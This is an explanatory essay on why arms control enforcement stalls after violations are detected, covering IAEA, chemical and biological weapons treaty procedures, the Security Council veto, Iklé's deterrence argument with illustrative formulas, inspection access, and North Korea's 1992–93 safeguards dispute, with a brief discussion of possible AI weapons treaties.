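# Why arms control enforcement stalls after a violation is found, and whether treaties on AI weapons would face the same problem

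## The steps between a suspected violation and a penalty

In arms control treaties, states agree to limit or give up certain weapons and the means of making them. The best known treaties cover nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. *Compliance and Enforcement*, a 2019 review by Revill, Borrie and colleagues for the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), describes outright violations as rare but deeply damaging to a treaty. Enforcement is what governments do to get from suspecting a violation to imposing a penalty that ends it. The process is slow and involves many participants. The American strategist Fred Iklé was already asking in 1961 what should follow the detection of a violation.

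### From declaration to penalty

The names vary from treaty to treaty, and some treaties lack several of the steps, but the full order runs roughly like this:

1. Declaration. Each member state reports the weapons, materials, sites or activities that the treaty covers.
2. Monitoring. An inspectorate, meaning the organisation or team that checks declarations and visits sites, compares the declaration with what it sees. Other governments watch with their own satellites and sensors, which treaties call "national technical means".
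3. Suspicion. The inspectorate or another government notices a mismatch and asks the state to explain it.
4. Inspection. If the explanation does not satisfy, inspectors ask for more than their routine visits. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) can request a special inspection, which may reach places the state never declared. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, one member can demand a challenge inspection of another at short notice.
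5. Finding. A body of member governments formally decides that the state has failed to meet its obligations. In the strict sense, only this decision establishes non-compliance.
6. Referral. That body reports the case to the UN Security Council.
7. Penalty. Treaty members suspend some of the state's rights, or the Security Council imposes sanctions, or governments act on their own.
8. Return to compliance. The state corrects the breach, inspectors confirm it, and governments lift the penalties.

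Dorn and Scott (2000), in *Compliance Mechanisms for Disarmament Treaties*, call the middle of this sequence "graduated exposure". It starts with quiet consultation, followed by formal recommendations, a deadline for compliance, publicity, and finally referral to the Security Council. Very few treaties specify the penalty. Governments, especially the major powers, have preferred to decide that case by case.

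### Collecting facts and judging compliance

Hardly any state admits to a breach. When North Korea refused access to IAEA inspectors in the 1990s, it offered a series of excuses and, as Dorn and Scott point out, claimed to be in full compliance. Someone therefore has to judge whether a breach occurred, and the people who collect the facts usually don't make that judgment.

In *Witness for the Prosecution*, Edward Ifft, a retired US State Department official, uses the standard terms: monitoring is gathering data, while verification is a political judgment about whether a state is keeping its obligations. (In everyday use, "verification" often covers both.) Inspection teams under the American-Soviet treaties could report an "ambiguity" but not a "violation". This made inspections less confrontational, and judging a violation might also require information that no inspector on site could have.

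In *Compliance Management Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019), Trapp, who spent 13 years at the chemical weapons inspectorate, describes how officials get from a suspected violation to a penalty. They turn the legal question of whether a state has kept its promise into technical questions that samples, records and interviews can answer, then judge the results against criteria that governments accept. Politics affects the second step. According to SIPRI's *Technology and politics*, a study of Cold War verification, satellite photographs and seismograph readings are at best useful for identifying suspicious activity, and nobody can separate the assessment that follows from the political atmosphere around it. Ifft warns that an agency may know enough to call a state non-compliant but should be careful about certifying that a state is compliant, because inspectors may not have visited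 the relevant site.

Breaches also vary widely in seriousness. The least serious are technical, such as a missed deadline, incomplete data or an unpaid contribution. The most serious are militarily significant and could upset a regional or strategic balance. Ifft places between them breaches of little substance that become important because the press or a legislature takes them up. International law has a narrower category, the "material breach", which means repudiating a treaty or violating a provision essential to its purpose.

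Technical breaches are common. At the end of 1999, more than two years after the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect, almost a third of the initial declarations due under it were still missing. The inspectorate treated many such lapses as "implementation deficiencies" and offered help, which Trapp attributes to a wish to avoid political animosity. That seems sensible for late paperwork, but the convention does not rank breaches by severity. Governments therefore have to decide in each case how serious a breach is, and a state with something to hide has an incentive to present a serious breach as a clerical one.

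### Four arrangements compared

| Arrangement | Who collects the facts | Who makes the finding | Penalties within the treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA safeguards | IAEA inspectors | Board of Governors | Loss of assistance, return of materials, suspension of membership rights |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Technical Secretariat of the OPCW | Executive Council of the OPCW | Suspension of treaty rights, recommended collective measures |
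| Biological Weapons Convention | Each state for itself | No treaty body | None |
| Two-party treaties | Each side, about the other | Each side, about the other | None |

Safeguards are the accounting, monitoring and inspection by which the IAEA checks that nuclear material is not diverted to weapons. Under Article XII.C of the IAEA Statute, inspectors report non-compliance to the Director General, who passes the report to the Board of Governors. If the Board finds non-compliance, it calls on the state to remedy it "forthwith" and must report it to all members, the Security Council and the UN General Assembly. The Board can take these steps together or one after another, as *Exposing Nuclear Non-compliance* explains, and the article sets no deadline for the report. The Board consists of states with advanced nuclear technology, which hold designated seats, and 22 elected members. It decides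 such questions by a simple majority of those voting, and no state has a veto. Suspending a state's membership rights requires a recommendation from the Board and approval by two-thirds of those present and voting in the General Conference, where every member state has a vote. The Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation, or VCDNP (2022), counted only six cases of safeguards non-compliance up to that year.

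The Chemical Weapons Convention has its own organisation, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). Its Technical Secretariat supplies the facts, its Executive Council of selected members handles day-to-day cases, and its Conference of all members has final authority. The Council needs two-thirds of its whole membership to make a substantive decision. But a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the Council vote to stop it, so on paper a single suspicious government can start one.

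Article XII of the Chemical Weapons Convention, *Measures to Redress a Situation and to Ensure Compliance, Including Sanctions*, sets out the penalties. If a state ignores the Council's request to correct a problem, the Conference may restrict or suspend the state's rights under the treaty. For serious damage to the treaty's purpose, the Conference may recommend collective measures, which cannot include force. Because these are only recommendations, each government chooses whether to take part. The Conference must bring the gravest cases to the United Nations.

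It is less clear who decides that a state has broken the convention. During the negotiations, some governments wanted each state to judge for itself, while others expected the Council to decide. Dorn and Scott report that the United States insisted that compliance should never come to a vote. The convention does not explicitly give the Council the power to decide, but Trapp infers it from the voting rules.

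The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, has no inspectorate. Filippa Lentzos notes in UNIDIR's *Compliance & Enforcement in the Biological Weapons Regime* (2019) that neither "verification" nor "enforcement" appears in its text. Members promise to consult one another, and a member that believes another is in breach may complain to the Security Council. The complaint should include "all possible evidence" (United Nations, 2004). A British draft of 1969 would have let the UN Secretary-General investigate alleged attacks. The final text, negotiated mainly between the United States and the Soviet Union, left investigations to the Security Council, where either could block them.

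Later efforts to fill the gap have so far failed. Talks on a protocol to give confidence in compliance ended in 2001 without agreement (UNIDIR, 2022). According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026), a new working group's seven topics include compliance and verification, and after its August 2026 session the group had five negotiating days left to finish its report for the 2027 review conference.

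Under two-party treaties, such as those between Washington and Moscow on nuclear missiles, each side monitors the other and raises complaints in a joint consultative commission. These commissions meet in secret and can discuss classified information. Ifft considers them generally effective, and the one for the 1991 START treaty produced more than 100 agreements and joint statements. But they have no neutral judge and no majority to outvote a guilty party. If the two sides cannot agree, the injured one can only tolerate the breach, respond in kind or leave the treaty. Wan, Tefera and colleagues (2026) note in *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* that New START, the last treaty limiting the two largest nuclear arsenals, expired in February 2026 with no successor in sight.

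### The Security Council veto

Only the Security Council can authorise force or impose sanctions that bind every state. It has 15 members, five of them permanent: China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. According to the United Nations' *Vote and Majority Required*, any decision that is not procedural needs nine votes in favour and no vote against from a permanent member. A permanent member that dislikes a text but does not want to block it can abstain. Parties to a dispute must abstain when the Council votes on peaceful settlement, but not when it votes on sanctions, so a permanent member can veto a penalty against itself.

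In October 2017, 11 of the 15 Security Council members voted to extend the mandate of a panel investigating chemical attacks in Syria, but Russia vetoed the text, as UN News reported in *Security Council fails to extend mandate of panel*. The veto stopped the panel's fact-finding, even though no penalty was under consideration that day. Dorn and Scott call the Council "virtually useless" against a permanent member or a state under its protection, and this is hard to dispute for binding penalties.

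A proposal in the Security Council can also fail because too few members support it. In November 2022 Russia asked the Council to investigate alleged biological weapons work by Ukraine and the United States. *Russia Loses Bid for UN Probe of Ukraine, United States* (Quinn, 2022) reports that this was the first time any state had sought a Council commission under the Biological Weapons Convention. The United Nations' *Security Council Rejects Text to Investigate Complaint* (2022) records two votes in favour, three against and ten abstentions. The draft needed nine votes in favour, so it would have failed even without a veto. Several of the abstaining governments said that Russia had not produced credible evidence. Making an investigation hard to start protects violators, but it also protects states from unsupported accusations.

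### Where a case can stop

Some cases never reach a finding. In 1997 Cuba accused the United States of attacking its potato crop with an insect pest. Members of the Biological Weapons Convention held a formal consultative meeting. Both governments and many others said they were satisfied with how it went, but the accusation remained unresolved.

Other cases are delayed between the finding and the referral. The IAEA Board found Iran in non-compliance on 12 June 2025 (The Express Tribune, 2026) but did not vote to refer it to the Security Council until 9 September 2026 (Gauquelin and Zappei, 2026).

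A case can also stop at the last step before a penalty, because referral does not oblige the Security Council to act. The IAEA Board reported North Korea to the Council and the General Assembly in 2003. Two years later, neither had acted, according to Ifft.

A penalty can also fail. In June 1994 the IAEA suspended its non-medical assistance to North Korea, which was refuelling a reactor without the required inspections. The freeze that followed came from a mixture of American threats and a very large offer, including two nuclear power plants and thousands of tonnes of oil. In April 2021 the members of the Chemical Weapons Convention suspended some of Syria's rights under the treaty. The Trench, a blog on chemical and biological disarmament, identifies this as the first use of Article XII in the treaty's 24 years. In November 2023 the members went further and recommended collective measures,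 also for the first time, as the OPCW (2023) announced, which suggests that the suspension had not worked.

### How much oversight treaties contain

Many agreements have no such procedure to begin with. Wan and colleagues sorted 128 arms control agreements, dated 1817 to 2021, from a database at Uppsala University in Sweden. They used four levels of oversight:

- verified compliance, where an independent body has access and can confirm what states report
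- demonstrated compliance, where states report on themselves and nobody checks
- consultation, where members can raise concerns but nothing binding follows
- no oversight

The last group was the largest, at nearly 40% of the agreements. There were 17 new agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s.

The count shows what governments have been willing to put in writing, but little more. It gives a minor regional agreement the same weight as the Chemical Weapons Convention. One heading in the article describes the figure as a share of "all regulated weapons", which is a different quantity. The levels also do not show whether anyone monitored compliance. Dorn and Scott list no compliance provisions for the 1963 treaty against nuclear tests in the atmosphere, yet the United States and the Soviet Union argued for years over whether Soviet tests had broken it. The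 boundaries between levels are disputable too. Wan and colleagues place the SALT agreements of the 1970s in an era of independent inspection, although those agreements relied on each side's own satellites and sensors. Most importantly, the count does not measure how often states cheated or what happened to them afterwards, so it cannot show that inspections cause compliance. Governments may accept inspectors mainly where they already intend to comply.

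### Autonomous weapons and AI weapons

Wan and colleagues made their count with military AI in mind, a field where major powers are resisting binding rules. The terms "autonomous weapon" and "AI weapon" matter for any future treaty. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. A drone is autonomous if it searches an area and picks its own target, but not if a pilot steers it to the target. "AI weapon" is a broader term that covers autonomous weapons and any other military system whose banned or limited function depends on AI. Software that proposes targets for an officer to approve would fall outside a ban on autonomous weapons, but it would count as an AI weapon if a treaty limited that use of AI.

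## Why detection alone does not deter cheating

In *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, a memorandum for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, Iklé (1960) argued that the risk of detection deters nobody unless something unpleasant follows. He developed the point in a January 1961 article for the magazine *Foreign Affairs*, when the main treaty under debate was a ban on nuclear tests. Negotiators, however, often treat inspection as the main protection against cheating, since a government that expects to be caught seems unlikely to break its word.

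### Iklé's argument

A government thinking about cheating weighs what it would gain against what would happen to it afterwards, so detection matters only because of what it leads to. Bull (1962), in *Is International Inspection Necessary?*, likewise held that being caught does not inconvenience a violator unless reprisals follow that make the violation not worth the trouble.

A violator can prepare for the reaction to being caught as well as prepare to hide. Roberts (2001), in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*, quotes Iklé's warning that inspection will not deter a state that thinks it can "discourage, circumvent, or absorb our reaction". It might discourage a reaction by threatening to walk out of other talks, circumvent sanctions by trading through a friendly neighbour, or put up with them in order to have the weapon.

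Iklé expected little from world opinion, because people forget. He thought economic and political sanctions would work better on cautious violators than on adventurous ones. He also thought they would be hard to keep up, because the injured government might care more about other policies than about punishing an evasion that had already succeeded. He still wanted the public to see evidence of a violation as authoritative and impartial. Bull doubted that such evidence would sway other governments, which mostly judge these questions by their own interests. In 1950, whether they called North Korea an aggressor depended more on their positions in the Cold War than on the reports of UN observers.

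That leaves military measures, and the obvious one is to restore the earlier balance. If one side secretly resumes nuclear testing, the other resumes too. According to Bull, this readiness was the sanction behind the informal halt to nuclear tests between 1958 and 1961. Iklé saw that such a threat gives a cheater very little to fear, and he described the cheater's outlook as "heads you lose, tails we're even". The cheater gains if nobody notices the evasion, and if somebody does, both sides end up roughly where they would have been without a treaty.

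A penalty that deters therefore has to leave the violator worse off than if it had never cheated. Iklé suggested a lasting military build-up by the injured side, which could eventually reverse the violator's military fortunes. This would require what he called a "double sacrifice" of higher defence spending and the risk of a faster arms race, and the injured side must show beforehand that it will accept both. He was pessimistic about this.

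The Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk tests the argument fairly well. The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty allowed early-warning radars only on the edge of a country, facing outward. When the two sides signed it, an illegal radar seemed very unlikely because it would almost certainly be detected. The Soviet Union built one anyway, 700 km from the nearest border, and the United States discovered it in 1983. Koch, Scheber and Guthe (2018), in *Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements*, conclude that Soviet leaders expected an American response they could tolerate. Moscow agreed to destroy the radar only in 1989, after six years of American pressure and a change of leadership.

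Koch and colleagues find that fear of detection and response had some effect in Weimar Germany and Iraq, though far from a complete one. But all four of their cases are violations, so their study cannot show how many governments considered cheating and decided against it because they expected to be discovered.

### A worked example

A simple formula shows how Iklé's premises fit together. The numbers are invented for illustration.

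Net gain from cheating = g × T − p × q × L

Here g is the yearly gain from the violation, and T is the number of years before a penalty takes effect. The probability of detection is p, the probability that a penalty follows detection is q, and L is the violator's loss from the penalty. A positive result means that the violator gains by cheating. Suppose the violation is worth 4 units a year and the loss from the penalty is 30 units.

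| Penalty | T | p | q | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast and likely | 1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | −17.6 |
| Slow but likely | 5 | 0.9 | 0.8 | −1.6 |
| Fast but unlikely | 1 | 0.9 | 0.3 | −4.1 |
| Slow and unlikely | 5 | 0.9 | 0.3 | +11.9 |
| Slow and unlikely, detection certain | 5 | 1.0 | 0.3 | +11.0 |

A cheater who faces a fast, likely penalty gains 4 units and can expect to lose 21.6, while one who faces a slow, unlikely penalty gains 20 and can expect to lose only 8.1. Perfect detection would reduce the second cheater's expected profit just slightly, from 11.9 to 11. Raising q from 0.3 to 0.4 would reduce it to 9.2, and imposing the penalty a year earlier would reduce it to 7.9.

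Better detection helps so little because the cheater's expected penalty depends on the chance of being detected (p) multiplied by the chance of being punished once detected (q). Raising p from 0.9 to 1 raises the expected penalty by 2.4 units when q is 0.8, but by only 0.9 units when q is 0.3. Inspectors are therefore most useful to governments that already intend to act on what they find.

With these numbers, cheating is profitable only when the penalty is both delayed and uncertain. In real cases the two probably tend to occur together, since the disagreements that delay a penalty also make it less likely to be imposed.

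### What the formula leaves out

The formula gives an honest state a payoff of zero, but honest states can suffer too if inspectors accuse them wrongly. Lippitz and Strait (1989), in *Deterrence of Arms Control Treaty Evasion by Suspect Site Inspections*, a study from the Lawrence Livermore laboratory in California, include this risk. They rank four outcomes for the inspected state. The best is cheating without a challenge, followed by complying without a challenge, then cheating and facing a challenge. The worst is complying and facing a false accusation. If the best outcome has a value of 1 and the worst a value of 0, the state complies as long as

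x(1 − V2) + y × V3 > 1

where x is the probability that a cheater meets a response and y the probability that an honest state is left alone. V3 is the value of unchallenged compliance and V2 the value of challenged cheating.

Suppose, again for illustration, that V3 is 0.7 and V2 is 0.2. If inspectors never accuse an honest state, compliance is the better choice once x passes about 0.38. If an honest state faces a one-in-five chance of a false accusation, that threshold rises to 0.55. False alarms weaken deterrence because they make compliance less rewarding. x covers both detection and response, because Lippitz and Strait assume that evidence which brings no response hardly concerns the inspected state. That assumption is Iklé's first premise in mathematical form.

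Inspections can also reduce the gain from cheating. A state that has to scatter its factories to hide them pays more for each illegal weapon, so g falls even if inspectors never find anything. But if a government insists that inspectors confirm what its satellite images show, and the suspected state moves the equipment before they arrive, the failed inspection makes it harder to justify a penalty. Detection and response are therefore not independent, although the formula assumes they are.

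The formula also oversimplifies time. It leaves out gains after T years, but those gains continue if no penalty ever comes. A state that completes its weapon in the fourth year may by then be too dangerous to punish. Leaders may also care less about a penalty five years away than about one next year.

Harsher penalties tend to be less likely, because the harshest, such as war or a full trade embargo, usually hurt the enforcer most. Leaders deciding whether to cheat act on their own guesses about how severe and how likely a penalty would be, and they often have much more at stake than the governments trying to stop them.

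### Iklé's question forty years later

By 2001 governments could judge Iklé's predictions against plenty of experience, most of it recent and discouraging, from Iraq and North Korea. Roberts counted nine changes since 1961, several of which looked helpful. The United States had joined more than 30 arms control measures, many treaties had their own bodies for handling complaints, and governments had learned more about when sanctions work. Robert Gallucci, who negotiated with North Korea for the United States, believed sanctions had helped change its leaders' minds.

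Other changes had made enforcement harder. Biological violations are more difficult to establish than nuclear tests because the line between defensive and offensive work is blurred. In a treaty with many members, a violation may threaten only a few of them. Middle Eastern states took little interest in North Korea's breach, and East Asian states took little interest in Iraq's. Several allies had also come to doubt American evidence, partly because the Reagan administration never substantiated its "Yellow Rain" claims of chemical and biological attacks in Afghanistan and Southeast Asia.

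Even the restorative measures that Iklé thought too weak were no longer available in some cases. The United States gave up its biological weapons in 1969 and saw little use in having them back, so it was not going to answer a Russian biological programme by rebuilding its own.

Roberts concluded that the problem had changed "hardly at all", although the setting had changed fundamentally. He found few cases in which anyone had brought a violator back into compliance without regime change. Iklé had called for a programme to deter evasion, and Roberts wanted a second programme to reverse it.

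Part of this assessment proved wrong. Roberts treated Iraq's illegal weapons programmes as a current military threat. As Koch and colleagues recount, coalition forces found after the 2003 invasion that virtually all of Iraq's banned weapons were gone, and that Iraq had eliminated most of its undeclared stocks soon after the 1991 war. Iraq had broken its duties to declare its weapons and give inspectors access, but it was much closer to disarmed than Washington believed.

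Iklé's argument is incomplete because he focuses on penalizing cheating and says little about making a return to compliance worthwhile. A penalty gives a violator no reason to stop if it will continue either way. According to Roberts, American leaders had hinted that sanctions on Iraq would stay until Saddam Hussein fell, even if inspectors declared the country free of banned weapons.

### Honest failure and deliberate cheating

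Iklé had in mind a violator who cheats on purpose. Chayes and Chayes (1993), in *On Compliance*, think such violators are unusual. More often, they argue, the treaty's wording is ambiguous, the state lacks the capacity to do what it promised, or the social and economic changes the treaty calls for take time. They consider sanctions costly, hard to organise and of doubtful effect, so their approach, known as the managerial view of compliance, is to clarify the rules, offer help and keep talking.

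The view fits what is known about bureaucracies. Once a treaty is in force, officials follow it by routine, and anyone who proposes an outright violation has a lot of persuading to do. But Chayes and Chayes acknowledge that a general tendency to comply is their working assumption, which nobody can confirm by counting. Their expectations about serious breaches also look too hopeful. They argued that if the Soviet Union built a missile defence in violation of the ABM Treaty, the United States would react with hostility in all areas. The Krasnoyarsk radar was a smaller breach of the same treaty, and the reaction was narrower. The United States refused to accept the radar but signed a new missile treaty with the Soviet Union in 1987 while the dispute continued.

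*Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996) quotes the managerial claim that conflicts most directly with Iklé's. Chayes and Chayes hold that a high chance of discovery deters a violator by reducing its expected gain, whatever the prospect of sanctions. In the formula, detection lowers g. This seems right for some violations. A secret stockpile meant for a surprise attack loses much of its value once the other side knows about it and can prepare. The claim is less convincing for a nuclear bomb, which may be worth more to its owner once everyone knows it exists.

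Downs and colleagues take the enforcement view. They accept that states usually comply with treaties, but suspect that this is because states usually sign easy ones. They compare the managerial writers to a school board member who attends orchestra concerts in two districts, one of which has cut rehearsals by 75%. She counts about as many mistakes in each and concludes that rehearsals are useless, overlooking that the orchestras with fewer rehearsals may have switched to easier music. SALT II, the 1979 agreement on long-range nuclear forces, was an easy treaty in this sense because it allowed the total number of weapons to grow by 50 to 70%.

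Downs and colleagues focus on a treaty's depth, meaning how far it makes states depart from what they would have done anyway. Deeper treaties create a stronger temptation to cheat and so need heavier punishment. The violator must lose at least as much from the punishment as it gained from cheating, regardless of how much the victim suffered. In their example, two countries would otherwise charge each other tariffs of 100%. The threat of two rounds of retaliation is enough to sustain a 5% cut, but even the threat of permanent retaliation cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37%.

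The history of arms control only partly supports the theory of Downs and colleagues that deep treaties need enforcement. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the size of warships and had no inspectors. Japan's cruiser *Atago* exceeded its announced size by 20%, and two American aircraft carriers came out at close to 36,000 tons against a limit of 33,000. Unclear wording or lack of money can hardly explain such large excesses. But the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles and the 1991 START treaty made deep cuts with no provisions for enforcement. Downs and colleagues answer that the Soviet political system was disappearing, so its earlier behaviour is a poor guide to what Moscow would have done without the treaties. That is plausible, but it makes their theory hard to refute, since they can attribute the success of any deep treaty without punishment to a change in what states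 wanted. Russia later broke the 1987 treaty, according to the American government, which helps their case.

A newer "punitivist" model, which centres on punishment, appeared in the *Nonproliferation Review* in 2022, along with a comparison of breaches of the biological, chemical and nuclear weapons treaties. The response depended on the scale of the breach and the identity of the violator. Governments followed the treaty's prescribed steps when the breach was large, but met small breaches with consultation and cooperation, whatever the text prescribed. Permanent members of the Security Council and their allies were practically immune to punishment. These patterns come from a handful of cases, but they are consistent with what one would expect given the veto.

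The managerial model suits late paperwork, such as the missing chemical weapons declarations, because the state gains little from its breach. A deliberate military programme calls for the enforcement model, because the state already understands the rules and can follow them. The punitivist model suits large breaches by states without a protector on the Security Council, because a treaty's own penalties could realistically reach them. When a permanent member commits the breach, the injured states are left with something like Iklé's double sacrifice.

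Governments seldom know at the start whether a violation is deliberate, since a cheater can pass off a serious breach as a clerical error. Consulting first is reasonable, but it gives a deliberate cheater more time before any penalty. If governments instead began with penalties, they would punish honest states for mistakes and, by Lippitz and Strait's reasoning, weaken those states' reason to comply.

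## Where inspectors may go and what they may see

Governments usually need evidence from inside the suspect state to learn whether a breach is deliberate, and inspectors can collect it only where a treaty lets them in. Treaties grant several kinds of access, and the broadest kinds are the hardest to use.

### The main access rights

| Right | Who can start it | Notice | If the state refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
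| Routine inspection | IAEA | 24 hours at most plants handling plutonium or highly enriched material, a week elsewhere | The Director General reports to the Board |
| Additional Protocol access | IAEA, if the state has joined the protocol | 24 hours, or two hours during a visit to the same site | The Director General reports to the Board |
| Special inspection | IAEA, after consulting the state | No fixed period | The Board can declare access urgent, then find non-compliance |
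| Challenge inspection | Any member of the Chemical Weapons Convention | 12 hours before the team enters the country | Refusal is a further breach, which the Executive Council can take up |

Routine inspections cover declared nuclear facilities. Inspectors compare the operator's records with the material on site, and the IAEA can make some visits unannounced. A refusal, such as Iran's since June 2025, is easy to notice. But a state can pass every routine inspection while it works on a bomb somewhere else. Iraq accepted safeguards in 1972 and still ran a secret nuclear weapons programme alongside its declared activities, as Goldschmidt recounts in *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2018).

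The discovery of that programme after the 1991 Gulf War led the IAEA Board to approve the Additional Protocol in 1997. States that join it report more of their nuclear activities and let inspectors visit more places, so that the agency can judge whether their declarations are complete. Joining is voluntary, and even the protocol has gaps. The IAEA's founding statute refers to access "at all times to all places and data", but Goldschmidt notes that states have agreed to much less. In 2005 the agency told its Board that it needed to interview people in Iran, read purchasing documents and visit certain military workshops, all of which went beyond Iran's formal obligations.

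The IAEA may ask for a special inspection of undeclared places if it considers the state's information inadequate, but the state must agree to the extra access. If the state does not agree, the IAEA's Board can decide that access is "essential and urgent" and call on the state to comply without waiting for arbitration, but the agency cannot force entry.

Inspectors can also visit undeclared places during a challenge inspection. *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, sets out the convention's timetable, which favors the accused state. The state learns the location at least 12 hours before the team reaches its border. After the team arrives, the state has 24 hours to accept the accuser's proposed boundary around the site or propose a wider one, and 36 hours to bring the team there. The two sides can argue about the boundary for another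 72 hours. The state must let the team into the site no later than 108 hours after it entered the country, so five days can pass between the warning and the first look inside. In the meantime, inspectors may check vehicles leaving the site, but not people or their private cars.

Once inside, inspectors work under managed access, a set of rules that lets the state protect secrets unrelated to the treaty. The state may remove papers, cover equipment and log off computers. It may limit sample analysis to checking whether listed chemicals are present, or have inspectors choose a certain share of the buildings instead of seeing them all. In return, it must make every reasonable effort to show that anything it hides is unrelated to the accusation, for instance by lifting part of a cover or letting inspectors look into a room from the doorway. The Additional Protocol allows similar precautions.

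### The trade-off between transparency and security

Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that even a government that intends to comply may insist on such limits, because access that reassures one side can leave the other more vulnerable. Inspectors who confirm that a military base holds no banned weapons may also learn how to attack it.

Their model has two states. One may secretly arm, and the other monitors it and can respond with sanctions, an arms build-up or war. For a treaty to work, monitoring has to be good enough that cheating does not pay. If the monitoring state relies only on its own satellites and spies, this requires

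δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

Here λ is the chance that a secret effort to arm succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that the monitoring state detects an effort that has not yet succeeded. S is the value a treaty creates by sparing both states an arms race or war, so it is the most the monitoring state can offer as a reward for compliance. G is how much better off the arming state would be with the weapon than under punishment, k is the cost of trying, and δ is the weight both states give to the next period. The left side is the reward the arming state can expect to lose by cheating, and the right side is what it can expect to gain.

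Suppose δ is 0.99, S is 10, G is 40 and k is 1. If the effort has a 10% chance of success in each period, the monitoring state needs a 22% chance of detecting it. Doubling the chance of success to 20% raises the required chance of detection to 62%, so weapons that a state can build quickly need much closer monitoring.

Inspections raise τ, but they also raise what the monitoring state could gain by attacking or out-arming its partner. With enough access, the monitoring state would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the treaty. A treaty is therefore possible only if the least access that deters cheating is below the most that the inspected state can safely allow. This condition is harder to meet when a weapon is small or resembles civilian goods, because inspectors need more access, or when a site holds other secrets, because the inspected state can safely allow less.

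Governments often limit inspections to places where they can tolerate them. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran provided for close monitoring of reactors and centrifuge plants but none at the military bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives for a bomb. Coe and Vaynman argue that this may have been the best deal available, because Iran could reasonably fear that inspections of its bases would help the United States choose targets.

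The model takes for granted that a cheater who is caught loses the benefits of the treaty, an assumption that Iklé would have questioned.

#### Missile silos

Missile silos are large and cannot move, so satellites can count them without anyone entering the country. Coe and Vaynman argue that American-Soviet talks on a missile freeze failed in 1964, and the similar SALT I talks later succeeded, because satellites had improved in between.

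Mobile intermediate-range missiles were harder to monitor. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere", then concluded that it could not accept its own proposal, because Soviet inspectors would have had the same freedom in American factories. The 1987 treaty allowed only more limited inspections, which included a sensor at the exit of a missile plant that could recognise a banned missile without revealing the design of permitted ones. American officials understood that the Soviet Union could still hide some violations. As Koch and colleagues point out, the inspections were also due to end ten years after the deadline for destroying the missiles, which proved too early, since Washington announced a Russian violation long after they had stopped.

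Silos also conceal information, because satellites cannot detect how many warheads a missile carries. START and New START limited warheads as well as missiles, so they let inspectors choose a missile and count its warheads, which were covered to hide their design. Well-designed procedures can evidently increase the access that a state considers safe.

#### Biological laboratories

Laboratories have the opposite properties. *Assessing Compliance with Arms Control Treaties* (2007), a study from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, notes that banned biological work needs so little material that it could be done in a closet. Inspectors would have to look almost everywhere, including in drug companies and biodefence laboratories. Companies feared losing business secrets, and defence officials feared that inspectors would learn things useful to an attacker. The United States argued that the inspections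 proposed in the protocol talks would not increase confidence in compliance anyway.

The theory predicts the failure of those talks. It does not explain as easily the Biological Weapons Convention itself, which governments signed in 1972 although nobody could reliably detect cheating from outside. The Soviet Union then ran a large secret programme. Perhaps the United States signed because it had already given up its own biological weapons and thought it had little to lose.

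The contrast with nuclear missiles also has a political explanation. Wan, Miars and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Quantify*, scored verification in 31 agreements on a scale of 0 to 100, using their own weights. START received the highest score, 58.7, and the Biological Weapons Convention received 18.8. They attribute the high scores to symmetry between Washington and Moscow, which had equal reason and equal ability to demand strict checks of each other. Treaties with many members rarely have that advantage. The two explanations could both be correct, and the scores do not show how much each contributes.

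### North Korea, May 1992 to April 1993

North Korea was the first country where the IAEA demanded a special inspection of undeclared sites. The country had joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985, but its safeguards agreement took effect only in April 1992. It submitted its first declaration on 4 May. The Los Angeles Times (1992) reported that the foreign minister had told a visiting American delegation that the agency "will be able to see anything it likes", including facilities missing from the declaration.

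North Korea declared that it had reprocessed damaged fuel rods once, in 1990, at a plant in Yongbyon called the Radiochemical Laboratory, and had obtained a small quantity of plutonium. Reprocessing dissolves used reactor fuel to separate the plutonium, which leaves radioactive waste. Inspectors took samples of the plutonium and the waste.

The make-up of plutonium and waste depends on the fuel's history in the reactor, so samples from a single batch should match. North Korea's did not. In a briefing published by the IAEA (1993), Director General Hans Blix compared the plutonium and the waste to two gloves from different pairs. The waste pointed to plutonium that North Korea had not declared, and the declared plutonium pointed to waste that it had not shown. Both suggested several rounds of reprocessing.

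The samples could show that more plutonium existed but not how much. It might have been grams, which would have been of little military use, or kilograms, which could have been enough for a bomb. A search for the plutonium itself was unlikely to succeed, because a few kilograms are no bigger than a fist. But according to Blix, separating one kilogram leaves about 200 cubic metres of waste, which is far harder to hide. Samples of the missing waste could have narrowed the estimate.

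Two places at Yongbyon looked like waste storage sites. Agency officials visited the first, a building under military control, in September 1992 and saw a single storey with some military equipment. They later saw satellite pictures, taken while it was being built, that showed a lower storey since hidden by landscaping. At the second site, pictures from that autumn showed workers covering the ground with earth, removing the road and planting trees.

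At a meeting in Vienna that ended on 1 December, Blix first asked for an informal visit, which he thought North Korea would find less dramatic than a special inspection. North Korea did not refuse outright, but no visit followed. In January its officials objected that the sites were military and unrelated to nuclear work, and that the agency had used information from another country. Blix replied that military equipment could not exempt a site inside a nuclear centre from inspection.

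He formally requested the special inspection on 9 February 1993. The IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993) lists what followed:

- On 25 February the Board called the access essential and urgent and gave Blix a month to report back.
- On 10 March North Korea cited an American-South Korean military exercise as a reason not to receive inspectors.
- On 12 March it announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Blix answered that its safeguards obligations continued for the three-month notice period.
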